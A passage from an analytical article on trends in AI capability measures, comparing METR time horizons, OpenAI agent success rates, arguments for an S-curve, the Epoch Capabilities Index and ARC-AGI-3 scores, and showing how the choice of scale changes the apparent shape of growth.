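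OpenAI's published figures only partly support him. From March to October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the type of curve METR uses to the midpoints of those two ranges gives the following horizons.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
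| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is not far from METR's trend since 2023. The 80% horizon barely moved. Two success rates are a thin basis for a curve, especially so far from the 80% mark, but the last figure agrees with Naam's, which he derived from fuller data. (He adjusted his upwards to allow for faulty tools and for tasks that nobody could have completed as stated.)

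A likely explanation is that OpenAI's agents are getting better at difficult work without becoming reliable at easy work. They succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor a training run but only 25% of attempts to write code for running finished models. Staff may also have given the agents harder jobs as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. Either way, METR's finding that the 50% and 80% horizons grow together does not seem to hold for this work. Marcus's objection to the 50% bar is therefore stronger for real research than for METR's tests.

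### Arguments for an S-curve

Modis would expect the time horizon to follow a logistic curve too. METR says that a logistic curve fits badly because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and that small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. But for the same reason, the data cannot rule out a ceiling. Jonas Moss, whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, argued in February 2026 that METR's data cannot be used to distinguish between different trajectories.

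Haosen Ge and two colleagues went further the same month and argued that the horizon had already passed the midpoint of an S-curve. The midpoint is half the ceiling, so if the horizon had passed it by the release of Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes, the ceiling could be at most 10 hours 40 minutes. METR later estimated the horizon at about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The Opus 4.6 estimate has too wide a range to prove much by itself, but the two together make such a low ceiling unlikely. Modis made a similar mistake about transistors in 2012.

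The limit on computing power for reinforcement learning is a better reason to expect slower growth than the shape of the curve. AI companies used a small share of their computing power for reinforcement learning in 2024, so they could increase the amount used for reinforcement learning much faster than their total. Once that share is large, the amount can grow only as fast as the total does. This would end a temporary boost and return the time horizon to slower exponential growth, but it doesn't imply a ceiling. AI that speeds up AI research would make the horizon grow faster.

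### Measures with other scales

The Epoch Capabilities Index seems to show less dramatic growth than METR's chart. According to iXBT, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024 on Epoch's figures, and by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of the index. Scores rose from 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which is close to a straight line.

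The two charts agree much more closely than they appear to. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, fourteen points a year amount to 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's rate since 2023. The same progress is linear in index points and exponential in hours, just as a linear rise in a chess player's rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning, so a critic who calls AI progress linear and an enthusiast who calls it exponential may be describing the same data.

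Neither chart shows a constant rate. Epoch AI calculates that the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, around the time METR's trend also steepened. Rates also differ between companies. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR investigation that found Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on Anthropic's version of the index. Naam attributes much of that speedup to Anthropic catching up with competitors, while METR thinks AI's help with research explains most of it.

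Tests scored from 0 to 100% are a poorer guide to the shape of growth. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models also reach the top of most tests too soon for anyone to draw a long-term trend line, which was the problem METR set out to solve.

ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case. It is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score was 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September under the foundation's standard conditions. The next table describes the two periods between these scores in three ways. The odds are the score divided by the difference between 100% and the score.

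| Period | Points gained per month | Growth in score per month | Growth in odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to 24 July | 7 | 2.8 times | 3.0 times |
| 24 July to 3 September | 24 | 1.7 times | 2.7 times |

Progress more than tripled in speed when measured in percentage points, slowed down when measured as a multiple of the previous score, and was nearly steady when measured by the odds. All three columns come from the same three scores, so none of them can show whether the underlying ability grew linearly, exponentially or in some other way. The ceiling alone produces much of the pattern. If a model's ability rises steadily, its score will rise slowly from zero at first, then steeply, and then level off below 100%.

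The jump in scores on ARC-AGI-3 therefore does not show that AI became 125 times more capable in less than six months, and a plateau near the top would not show that progress had stopped. On the day of the 62.7% result, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% with software that OpenAI designed to help it manage its notes on earlier moves. With that software, even a far more capable successor could score only 0.1 percentage points higher.
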